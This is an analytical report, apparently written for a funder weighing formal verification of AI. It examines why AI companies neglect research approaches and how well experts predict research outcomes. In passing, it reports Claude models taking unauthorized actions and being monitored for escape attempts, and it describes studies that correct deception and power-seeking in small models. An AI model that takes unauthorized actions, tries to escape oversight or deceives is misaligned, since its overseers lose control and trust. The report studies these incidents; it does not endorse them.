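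Companies also shifted effort toward work close to control, an approach with no company papers two years earlier. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped training in some environments while it installed real-time monitoring and strengthened the enclosures in which it tests models. The new monitor ends a task and alerts a person if a model seems to be trying to escape, Fortune (2026) reports, and OpenAI introduced a tool that automatically pauses a model if staff cannot resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

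Anthropic's move of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work is poor evidence that the recent cyber incidents changed the company's priorities. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as part of the response to the incidents, but Fortune dates its start to April, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes it as a temporary measure from an earlier companywide push. Casar's office notes that Anthropic began looking for incidents only on 23 July, so they cannot have prompted a decision made in April. The company may already have been planning the move, since its published Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security and alignment and says many of them will probably need large efforts across the company. Another possible reason is that more capable models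 would have made a theft more damaging.

The changes after July are better evidence, but the incidents gave Anthropic new information as well as putting it under pressure. It later admitted that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It added tests aimed at the problem, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and expanded its alignment training. A laboratory that cared only about safety, and not about its reputation, would probably have done the same after learning what its models had done.

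Some of the information was not new, however. Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on biased reasoning towards a convenient conclusion and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and it had already described both tendencies in documents accompanying earlier models. The company knew about the problem, though not how severe it was, and acted much more forcefully once outsiders knew too. This slightly supports the misaligned-incentives argument, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the response was due to the severity of the problem and how much to the publicity.

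How the incidents were discovered also matters for interpreting neglect. The earliest incident Anthropic had disclosed by the time Casar's office wrote had gone unnoticed for about three months. (Anthropic later found another from January.) The company already had the records but only started checking them two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted it to look. Its earlier neglect therefore did not reflect a judgment that the question was unimportant.

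Anthropic also said that the world would benefit if AI companies adopted a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating their pace. A company caught in a race would say that, since slowing down alone would give up ground to its rivals. (So might one that was looking for a respectable reason not to slow down alone.)

Most of the announced changes involve monitoring, testing, access and more of the alignment training the company already did. Two months of announcements are too little to show whether any company has reconsidered verification. A cleaner test would need a change in liability or customer demands that affected some AI companies more than others and revealed nothing about how their models behave.

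### Work that stays inside the companies

Announcements and papers show only what companies choose to reveal. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons, and note that it is no longer purely a research laboratory and now has a commercial product. An outsider who read only the papers might mistake the fall for a loss of interest.

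Delaney and colleagues list several reasons to keep safety work private. A technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so publishing it helps competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Details of a defence can help attackers. Researchers may also not want the trouble of writing a paper. These reasons apply more to some approaches than to others. Robustness work is especially likely to stay private, whereas interpretability work is fairly harmless to publish. Some of the difference between their 19 and 10 papers may therefore reflect how much companies disclose rather than how much research they do.

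A study that counts only formal papers would also miss work published elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for example, carried several pieces in March 2026, including one on an AI agent that automates safety training. Entire models can stay hidden for a time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the public learned from a risk report in August 2026 that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than the best it had announced.

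The foundation can estimate how much secrecy should matter. In the earlier example, neglect by five independent companies lowered the estimated probability that verification is promising from 20 percent to 1.3 percent. Suppose instead that a company working on verification publishes something only half the time. Each company then has a 0.75 chance of showing no sign of work if the approach is promising (up from 0.5) and a 0.95 chance if it is not (up from 0.9). Over five companies the Bayes factor is 0.31, and the estimate falls only to about 7 percent, which is still above the 2 percent at which the project is worth its cost.

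The same secrecy also weakens the case for a grant, because on these assumptions there is a 28 percent chance that at least one of the five companies is already working on verification in private. If so, the foundation's $10 million might pay for a result that a company was about to reach, although a public proof could still be useful if the company planned to keep its proof secret.

Secrecy can also hide failures. A company has little to gain by publishing a failed attempt at verification, and its silence may lead a competitor to waste effort on the same approach. The company might still tell a funder about the failure in confidence.

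## What became of AI approaches that the leading companies passed over

People mostly remember the neglected ideas that later won and forget the ones that failed.

Brin (2025), a co-founder of Google, recalls in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that he and his colleagues offered their search method to the internet company Excite for $1.6 million, and that Excite wasn't very interested. He also recalls an earlier idea for ordering pizza on the web. His site faxed each order to the restaurant, and it flopped because restaurants rarely checked their fax machines. Excite's lack of interest now looks like a historic mistake, but other companies get no credit for avoiding the failed pizza idea.

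Suppose companies pass over 100 approaches, of which five would have worked. If historians write about four of those five and only two of the 95 failures, a reader who counts the histories will conclude that the companies were wrong two times in three, when in fact they were wrong one time in twenty.

The historical record also leaves out approaches that would have worked but that nobody tried, so even a complete list of attempts could make companies look better at choosing approaches than they were.

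It helps to compare cases that ended differently by asking the same questions about each: who could have pursued the approach, who would have made money from it, who did pursue it, and what happened. A few cases can show why companies stayed away and how much an outsider could have inferred at the time, though they can't supply the missing failure rate.

### Google, OpenAI and larger language models

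Google was in the best position to build very large language models. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's models. According to Brin, Google had been developing its own AI chips since around 2013 and had data centres on a scale few others could match. It also had many ways to make money from software that could write and answer questions.

OpenAI was far smaller but made the larger early commitment. In 2020 it released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

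Brin says that Google "messed up" by not taking the transformer seriously enough and not investing enough in the computing power to scale it. He says the company was also too scared to release a chatbot to the public, because chatbots "say dumb things". That fear was a commercial reason for holding back, so it isn't evidence about whether larger models would work.

Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an interview with David Luan, adds an organisational reason. Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. At Google he found a "credit marketplace", where researchers spent their allotted credits on chips at prices that varied with demand. Anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, was already talking about a trillion-parameter model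 in 2017. Luan thinks Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its chips.

When a company requires unanimous agreement, its neglect of an approach reveals little about what its experts believe. Suppose 20 colleagues must all agree to a run, and each independently agrees with probability 0.9 if the approach is promising and 0.8 if it isn't. The company would then pass over a promising approach 88 percent of the time and an unpromising one 99 percent of the time, which gives neglect a Bayes factor of 0.89. Neglect would lower a 20 percent estimate that the approach is promising only to 18 percent, even though the colleagues together know a good deal about it.

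OpenAI's staff didn't know about the marketplace. Luan remembers waking up stressed every day while they were scaling up GPT-3, because he assumed Shazeer was doing the same work with more chips and would finish first. Google had neither raced ahead in private, as Luan assumed, nor considered and rejected the approach, as an outsider might have inferred from its inaction.

OpenAI was not certain that it had chosen well either. Luan says that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever kept predicting a world covered in data centres, but that the direction became clear only when results started to come in. The work also offered little academic prestige. When Luan helped Alec Radford write the paper on GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, they noticed how short their description of the design was. They expected eminent researchers to hate the paper for its lack of novelty. Anyone who needed those researchers'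 approval therefore had a reason to work on something more novel.

Both accounts were given in hindsight, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. Luan was also running a start-up when he gave the interview, and a story in which a focused company beats a larger one suited him. But Brin was admitting his own company's mistake, and the two accounts fit together. Some people at Google believed in much larger models, but the company didn't give them enough chips or want to release the product.

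The leading companies didn't neglect large language models for long. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI after a demonstration of GPT-2, and OpenAI needed the money for larger models. By 2022 Google had trained a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3.

The efficient-neglect reply therefore fails here if it relies on a single company's neglect, even if that company had the inventors and the chips. It is stronger as a claim about companies in general, because another company took up the approach within a few years. A charity that saw the potential of larger language models in 2019 and funded some would have been right about the science, but its money would have changed very little.

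### Cyc and hand-written common sense

In 1984 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began building Cyc, a system meant to get common sense from statements that people wrote down. He planned to include about a million of them. Lenat (1995) gives some examples: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found such facts. They picked passages at random and looked for what the writer had left unsaid. If someone writes that a horse was led into a barn while its head was still wet, every reader knows that the head is the horse's, so Cyc has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff made each fact as general as they could (animals have heads), translated it into formal logic and checked it by hand.

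A reasoning program then combined the facts. Cyc's staff could enter the rules that people love their children, that they are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. From these and a few other rules, the program could infer that someone watching a daughter take her first step is probably smiling, and list every step of the argument.

A group of American technology companies paid for the early work on Cyc. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), they feared that Japan's AI programme would do to them what Japanese firms had done to American carmakers, so they set up a research consortium called MCC. MCC supported Cyc for a decade and asked only for a report once or twice a year. In 1994 Cyc became an independent company, Cycorp. By 2005 it had earned about half its revenue from US government agencies and the rest from companies.

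A computer with common sense would have been very valuable, and its owner could have kept the collection of facts private and charged for access. Difficulty in capturing the profits therefore can't explain why other companies stayed away.

By 2023 the project had taken 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. At a rough guess of $100,000 per person-year, that comes to $200 million.

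Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Such uses fell well short of the original aim. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) called the effort impressive but concluded that Cyc still didn't provide a generally useful common-sense service. People's questions never quite matched its precise concepts, and developers had to tailor it to each application.

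*One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the large technology companies had lost interest in Lenat or forgotten him, and that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos had called Cyc the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Even Marcus, in his admiring obituary *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, acknowledges that many people who know of the project dismiss it.

Lenat told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that perhaps half of Cyc's funding moved it in the direction it needed to go, since paying customers wanted other things. A patient donor might have spared Cyc that problem, but more money probably wouldn't have helped much, because Cycorp tried larger teams and found that they generally got less done in total.

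Outsiders also lack a good measure of how far Cyc fell short. *Commonsense Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2016) quotes reviewers of the field who complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. They wanted one because if Cyc had run into difficulties, others could learn from the mistakes, and if it was useless, others could stop worrying about reinventing it.

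Cyc's disappointing results don't mean it was a bad bet in 1984. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, a blog post quoting a press profile, reports that Lenat put his chance of success at 10 to 20 percent. With a 15 percent chance, a $200 million project is worth its cost if success would be worth more than about $1.3 billion, which seems a modest value for a computer with human common sense.

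The later neglect is much easier to defend. The companies knew about the approach, had paid for a ten-year trial, and could have profited if it worked. Other methods also overtook it. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes great progress on many of the jobs Lenat had planned for Cyc, including machine translation and understanding speech. Most of that progress came from systems that learn from data. But according to the paper, researchers still haven't settled how far a system can get without everyday common-sense knowledge, and it proposes a new, open collection of such knowledge.

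Lenat himself eventually wanted to combine logic with language models. He and Marcus suggested using each to check the other. A language model's claim is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and so is a logical conclusion if nothing like it ever appears in human writing.

### Chollet's puzzles and what companies absorbed

A company can reject an approach as a whole and later adopt parts of it, which makes it hard to say who was right. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles to test whether AI systems could reason about problems they hadn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

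Chollet argued that scaling alone would not be enough, because a larger model trained on more data would still depend on patterns it had already seen. He favoured adding program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples and then runs that program on the new grid.

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of these puzzles, company systems scored 3.0 percent in May 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its own system scored 95.0 percent. Self-reported scores warrant some caution, but generous scoring is unlikely to explain a gain of 92 points in sixteen months.

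The big companies weren't stuck for many years, contrary to what some might have taken Chollet to predict. His actual claim is harder to judge, because the companies didn't rely on scaling alone. They also trained models to work through a problem at length before answering. Such a model can try a rule, check it against the examples, and try another if it fails. Models can also write and run short programs. These methods resemble the search that Chollet recommended, except that models learn much of it in training, whereas people traditionally designed the search in program synthesis by hand.

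Brin, too, thinks scaling gets too much credit. He says better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power over the last decade or so, and that people notice the scaling because they can see companies building data centres and buying chips. He remembers a comparison from graduate school in which algorithms for simulating the motion of many bodies under one another's gravity had improved far more since the 1950s than computers had.

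The companies made the better practical decision by keeping their language models and adding what was missing. It is still uncertain whether the additions were essential. To test this directly, a company could increase only the size of the model and its training data, leave out the long reasoning, and measure how the score changed, but it would gain little by publishing the result.

Verification might spread in the same piecemeal way. A company that would never try to prove a whole AI system safe might still train its models to write software along with a proof that it is correct. Its neglect of the larger aim would then be weak evidence about the smaller one.

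### The hardware lottery

A method can also lose because nobody has built suitable hardware for it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for a long time. Neural networks looked that way to many researchers before 2012, when they began to run well on graphics chips.

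Suppose the standard way of building a language model needs 100 units of calculation and uses half of a chip's capacity, so it takes 200 units of chip time. A rival method needs only 40 units of calculation, but its steps suit the chip so badly that it uses only 5 percent of the capacity. It therefore takes 800 units of chip time, four times as much as the standard method. On a chip that let it use half the capacity, it would take only 80. A company that rejects the rival method may be making the right choice for this year's chips but passing over the better method.

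Engineers increasingly design AI chips for particular kinds of model, such as the transformer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and refines it in several rounds. Text diffusion might be better in the long run, but it lacks efficient hardware. The paper adds that favoring approaches that suit existing hardware also has a benefit, because it concentrates effort on what people can make work now.

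AI companies influence which approaches succeed by shaping the hardware available to run them. Google moved from graphics chips to chips of its own design as its use of neural networks grew, and Luan says that OpenAI worked closely with the chip maker Nvidia. The approaches these companies already favour therefore run on better machines each year, and the alternatives look worse by comparison even if nobody has learned anything new about them.

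Researchers have some influence over which machines get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for machines that aren't yet widely available. If the algorithms look good, manufacturers have a reason to build the machines. A foundation with $10 million can't design a competitive AI chip, but it could pay researchers to write such algorithms or to simulate how a method would perform on different hardware.

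Slow hardware is a poor explanation for Cyc's failure, because computers became vastly faster over its four decades. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle answer any question Cyc could express. Lenat says in a footnote that the prover ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The staff switched it off about a decade before 2023, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Lenat and Marcus think that a fast general method for reasoning in a logic as expressive as Cyc's probably doesn't exist. Cyc got its speed from more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, including one that balances chemical equations.

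The foundation could similarly ask the people proposing verification how fast the computation needed for a proof grows with the size of the AI system. If it grows in proportion to the system, better chips could make the approach practical. If it doubles every time the system gets 10 percent larger, verifying a system twice the size takes about 150 times as much computation, and no plausible chip will make the approach practical.

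### Investors who back other designs

Investors may fund others to pursue an approach that all the largest AI companies have put aside. The best-known recent case is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. He left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years, having publicly called language models a dead end on the way to truly intelligent machines. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he still thought so.

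LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change when somebody acts in it. According to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, the company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture fund and Bpifrance, a French state investment bank. Earlier rumours had put the company's target at about half the amount it raised.

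Meta pursued the idea itself for a while. LeCun led its fundamental research laboratory for more than a decade, and in 2022 he introduced the design on which AMI is building. Meta has since reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, whom LeCun calls inexperienced. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that LeCun could imagine AMI working with Meta on products such as its smart glasses. A large company may therefore neglect an approach partly because it expects to buy or license the results later. It would then be leaving the risk to others, and its neglect would be weak evidence that the approach will fail.

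If world models work, AMI and its investors should be able to collect much of the value. The company expects the earliest uses to be in factories and hospitals, whose owners can pay. Other investors evidently see money in the idea too. Observer reports that World Labs, founded by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February 2026 and General Intuition raised $134 million in October 2025. With AMI's funding, that makes nearly $2.2 billion in about five months, more than ten times the rough estimate for Cyc's whole history.

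The results so far are too limited to show whether Meta was right to choose differently. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers that researchers close to LeCun released in late May, before peer review. The papers offered some theoretical support for the design but also showed that current models remain brittle. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, had warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and wouldn't have a product in three months or revenue in six.

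Investment in world models is weak evidence that they are promising. LeBrun predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funds. If he was even partly right, some of the deals may be part of an informational cascade. By June, ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) was calling world models the next frontier for computer scientists who see too many limitations in language models.

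LeCun's reputation must also have helped. Few researchers could raise a billion dollars for work with no early product, and an equally good approach might have no famous advocate. Investors' support for AMI shows that an approach outside the main companies' plans can get funding, but not that good approaches usually do.

AMI planned to release open-source code and build a community around it. But *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes AMI and its competitors as highly secretive by September. They too may therefore have done more than their published results show.

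### Work that still attracts no private money

Financial databases record investments, but nobody records every proposal investors reject. Outsiders therefore have to work out which approaches lack private money by asking who would profit from them.

Investors are put off by research whose benefits a company can't largely keep for itself, and they have little reason to pay for evidence that an idea doesn't work. A long wait doesn't always put them off, as AMI shows. An interest in safety doesn't always do so either, since LeBrun presents world models as suitable for uses where reliability, controllability and safety matter.

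Several of these cases lack that kind of evidence. An independent evaluation of Cyc would have helped later researchers, but no company stood to profit from it. The same is true of an experiment measuring how much of the progress on Chollet's puzzles came from scaling alone, and of a fair comparison of transformers and text diffusion on hardware that suits each. These studies would probably cost far less than the systems they concern, and a charity could publish the results.

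An approach that takes a decade, needs thousands of chips and has no famous advocate may be too slow for companies and too expensive for universities. Brin expects companies to remain reluctant to pay for work that needs about a decade of pure research, and he suggests that radically new ideas may still need some years in a university. But Jennifer Widom, Stanford's dean of engineering, said at the same event that universities don't come close to having the computing power that companies have, so her colleagues study how to do more with less.

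Chip makers have long paid for formal verification to prove that their circuits calculate correctly, because faulty chips are expensive to replace. Investors might also back a company that proves AI-written software correct, since the software's buyers would benefit. They have less reason to fund proofs about how a large AI model will behave if most of the benefit goes to people who never buy the model.

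The foundation should therefore find out which of these the applicants are offering. It could also ask whether they have approached investors, and whether any who refused expected too few customers or had found that the proofs became unmanageable on larger models.

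## Tests of whether funders can pick good research

Investors who misjudge formal verification lose their own money, but the foundation does not, so people who doubt non-market funders expect it to choose badly. Klinger and colleagues want public money to keep AI research diverse, but they concede much of this argument and name three obstacles.

The first is that officials have the most incentive to back whichever AI technology looks strongest now, because it is most likely to produce economic results soon. Talk of a global AI race adds to that incentive. Officials also have less reason to fund a more varied field because other countries may get some of the benefits.

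Funders also have poor information. Researchers and companies know more about the quality of their work than the official who reads the application, so they can exaggerate it to win money. Ideas outside the mainstream, where a funder of neglected approaches has to look, are even harder to assess.

Klinger and colleagues also doubt that grants alone would change much, because most public research budgets are small beside those of the large technology companies. They want governments to give companies reasons to change as well, for example by penalising failures of AI systems.

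A foundation with its own endowment has no voters to please, so it may escape part of the incentive problem, but it still has the other two. Researchers have tested the information problem most directly, by comparing reviewers' predictions with what happened. (Demsetz, who wanted critics of the market to show that governments would do better, would presumably have approved.)

### Review scores at the National Institutes of Health

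The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research for the US government, asks panels of scientists to score each application. It then funds proposals in order of score until the year's budget runs out, according to Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview with the economist Leila Agha.

*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) tested whether reviewers' scores predict results, using more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to its abstract, reprinted by beSpacific, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations. The relationship held after controlling for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and degrees, so the reviewers were doing more than rewarding applicants' credentials.

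Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* reports that grants with scores 10 points worse were 19 percent less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14 percent less likely to produce a patent. Lars Lefgren, an economist who commented on the findings, took them to mean that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed 102,740 of the grants (the count is from Lab Manager) and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Among applications that reviewers ranked in the top 20 percent, better scores were still associated with more papers and citations, but they accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in how productive the grants were.

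Both results can be true. A score can separate the averages of two large groups of grants and still be nearly useless for predicting one grant. If scores and results followed bell curves, a score that explained 1 percent of the variation would identify the more productive of two grants about 53 percent of the time. (Citations are far more lopsided than a bell curve, so this is only a rough guide.)

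Neither analysis could include what rejected applicants would have done with the money. This matters because a good predictor can look poor within a group it was used to select. For example, last year's times barely predict who will win an Olympic sprint final, although they would easily distinguish the finalists from the general public.

Assuming the same bell curves, and that reviewers are as good at ranking bad applications as good ones, a score that explained 1 percent of the variation in the top fifth would explain about 4 percent among all applications. Reviewers would then pick the better of two random applications 57 percent of the time. They may well do better than that at spotting hopeless applications, but data on funded grants can't show whether they do.

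How useful a review is therefore depends on how much money there is. Lab Manager reports that the NIH had recently funded only about the top 10 percent of proposals. With a budget that tight, most of the hard decisions are between good applications, and reviewers' scores help least with those. A foundation has an easier job if it receives ten proposals and half of them are hopeless.

Citations are also an awkward measure for funders of neglected work. Reviewers and the people who cite papers belong to the same field and may share its fashions, so high scores and high citation counts may partly reflect the same taste. The patent result is somewhat reassuring because patents don't depend on other scientists' approval in the same way.

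### Which of two AI ideas will work

AI research allows a more direct test, because many ideas are scored on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing methods. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked which idea had scored better on more of the benchmarks.

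In one test, 25 specialists in language processing, who had written nearly 19 papers each on average, judged 45 pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, in a topic they knew, and took about nine minutes per pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is about as good as tossing a coin.

With only 45 pairs, the specialists' true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 34 to 63 percent. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate specialist on each topic after seeing the results, and these five together scored 60.0 percent. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people tossing coins would average 69 percent, so that score is not evidence of skill.

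The specialists' agreement is similarly unimpressive. Each agreed with the majority of their group 75 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

In the specialists' defence, they spent nine minutes on a summary, while a careful foundation can read the earlier papers, interview the applicants and ask for a pilot. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as challenging, and the ideas came from published papers, so most of the obvious failures had already been filtered out.

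Language models did no better at first. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51.9 percent of the time on the full test of 1,585 pairs. Wen and colleagues then trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. The trained system scored 77 percent on the full test and 64.4 percent on the specialists' 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues marked the system wrong whenever its answer changed with the order of the two ideas, but did not apply this rule to the specialists.

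Since a model could learn to predict the outcomes, they weren't pure luck, and the specialists were missing something learnable. Part of the problem may be that they weren't sceptical enough about mathematics. When the more mathematically complex idea had lost, the specialists often picked it, while the trained system mostly did not. Formal verification is among the most mathematical areas of AI research, so the foundation should be careful not to mistake difficult equations for a good chance of success.

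The most relevant test of the trained system used 33 pairs, each comparing a new, unpublished idea with an established method. The system was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. Someone who always picked the established method would also have been right on some of the pairs.

Follow-up work has used far more data and smaller models. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public benchmark rankings. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, picked the more successful idea 61.1 percent of the time. A model with only 8 billion parameters reached 77.1 percent after training on past pairs.

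The main test is easier than a funder's job in two ways. It leaves out pairs of ideas whose results were close, which are the hardest for reviewers to judge. The test ideas also came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model did not have to predict the results of later ideas, whereas it did in the 2025 experiment.

A foundation could use such a model cheaply to rank proposals for improving existing methods. It would be much less useful for a neglected approach, because there are few past results to learn from. There is also no benchmark that compares verification with other approaches, such as training on human feedback.

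### Ratings before and after the work

Choosing the likely winner on a benchmark is a narrower task than judging a proposal. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that reviewers had already rated. Some of the ideas came from researchers and others from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The recruits chose their topics, and each was assigned an idea at random. They spent 103 hours on average carrying out the ideas and wrote short papers on the results. Another 58 reviewers then rated the projects without knowing whether the ideas came from a person or an AI.

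| Average rating out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected or actual effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Expected or actual effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

A foundation that relied on the first set of ratings would have preferred the AI's ideas by a clear margin. After the projects were done, the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ideas on every measure, though with so few projects that difference could be chance. The AI's ideas also fell further from their first ratings than the human ideas did, and chance is unlikely to explain the size of that difference.

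The first ratings also barely predicted which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between first and later overall ratings was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. The AI ideas that reviewers first rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting later, with a correlation of −0.32.

These correlations are imprecise. With 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so reviewers may have had modest foresight that the experiment could not detect. Each rating also averages a few people's opinions, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation toward zero.

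Reviewers' comments help explain the gap. Before the work was done, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One called a project publishable "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Afterwards, they commented on the actual results and on missing comparisons and high computing costs that they had rarely mentioned before.

Reviewers could have caught some of the problems earlier. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others planned to have people judge the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one of these, the planned study with native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the reviewers' excitement. (Leaving out all six does not change the main findings.)

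The foundation could take two steps that don't need much research taste. It could ask its reviewers to estimate separately how likely the proofs are to work and how much it would matter if they did. It could also have someone check that the data, staff and computing time in the budget exist.

This evidence covers only ideas for prompting language models that one person could test within three months. Years of work on verification might be easier or harder to judge. Si also worked on the prediction experiment, which took its 33 unpublished pairs from this project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

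These results weaken the efficient-neglect reply as well as the case for foundations, because AI companies hire from the same pool of specialists. Suppose a company rejects verification without trying it, and its judgements are right 57 percent of the time, whether an approach is good or bad. The Bayes factor is then 0.43 divided by 0.57, or about 0.75, so the rejection lowers a 20 percent estimate that verification is promising only to 16 percent.

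### Replacing judgement with cheap trials

If experts cannot predict well which research will succeed, funders could rely less on prediction and try more ideas. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

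Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days and could read one another's results. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and received a score. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method closed on several benchmarks. A method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero, and Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

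For comparison, they paid 28 researchers, each of whom had published on one of the faults, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent.

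Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a typical error of 3 points, the best one would look about 8 points better than it was, which is far too little to explain the difference on deception. The leading methods also reduced the faults on benchmarks the agents had never worked with.

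The mismatch is useful here because the foundation has to choose between paying for expert judgement and paying for trials. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for two days to test 150 methods therefore cost about $960, plus the hardware for training, while paying one researcher for eight hours to come up with one method cost $1,200.

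Expert guidance at the start made no detectable difference either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and another 30 without one, and the two sets did about equally well. Every run began with a survey of published human research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are worthless. It does suggest that the starting point of the search matters little when a trial takes half an hour.

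Agents also outperformed human researchers in an earlier experiment on a different problem, training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Both projects came at least partly out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and used problems with clear scores. Anthropic also sells the model behind the agents in the larger experiment, so an independent replication would be valuable.

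Cheap trials shifted some of the need for taste to deciding which faults mattered and choosing benchmarks that captured them, which people still had to do. When agents worked toward a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also expect harder faults to appear only in work that lasts for days, which would make each trial slow and expensive. They suggest training models to forecast which methods will work before anyone runs them.

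Much alignment research cannot be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research of this kind could look compelling while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. A foundation could then pay for thousands of trials and become more confident in a wrong answer.

The agents also explored less widely than you might expect from the number of trials. One basic technique from the literature appeared in 98 percent of their methods for telling users what they want to hear, and another appeared in 95 percent of their methods for power-seeking. Companies similarly concentrate on familiar approaches. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power-seeking and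 worse on telling users what they want to hear. The agents are good at finding strong versions of known approaches, but a funder who wants them to look elsewhere may have to require it.

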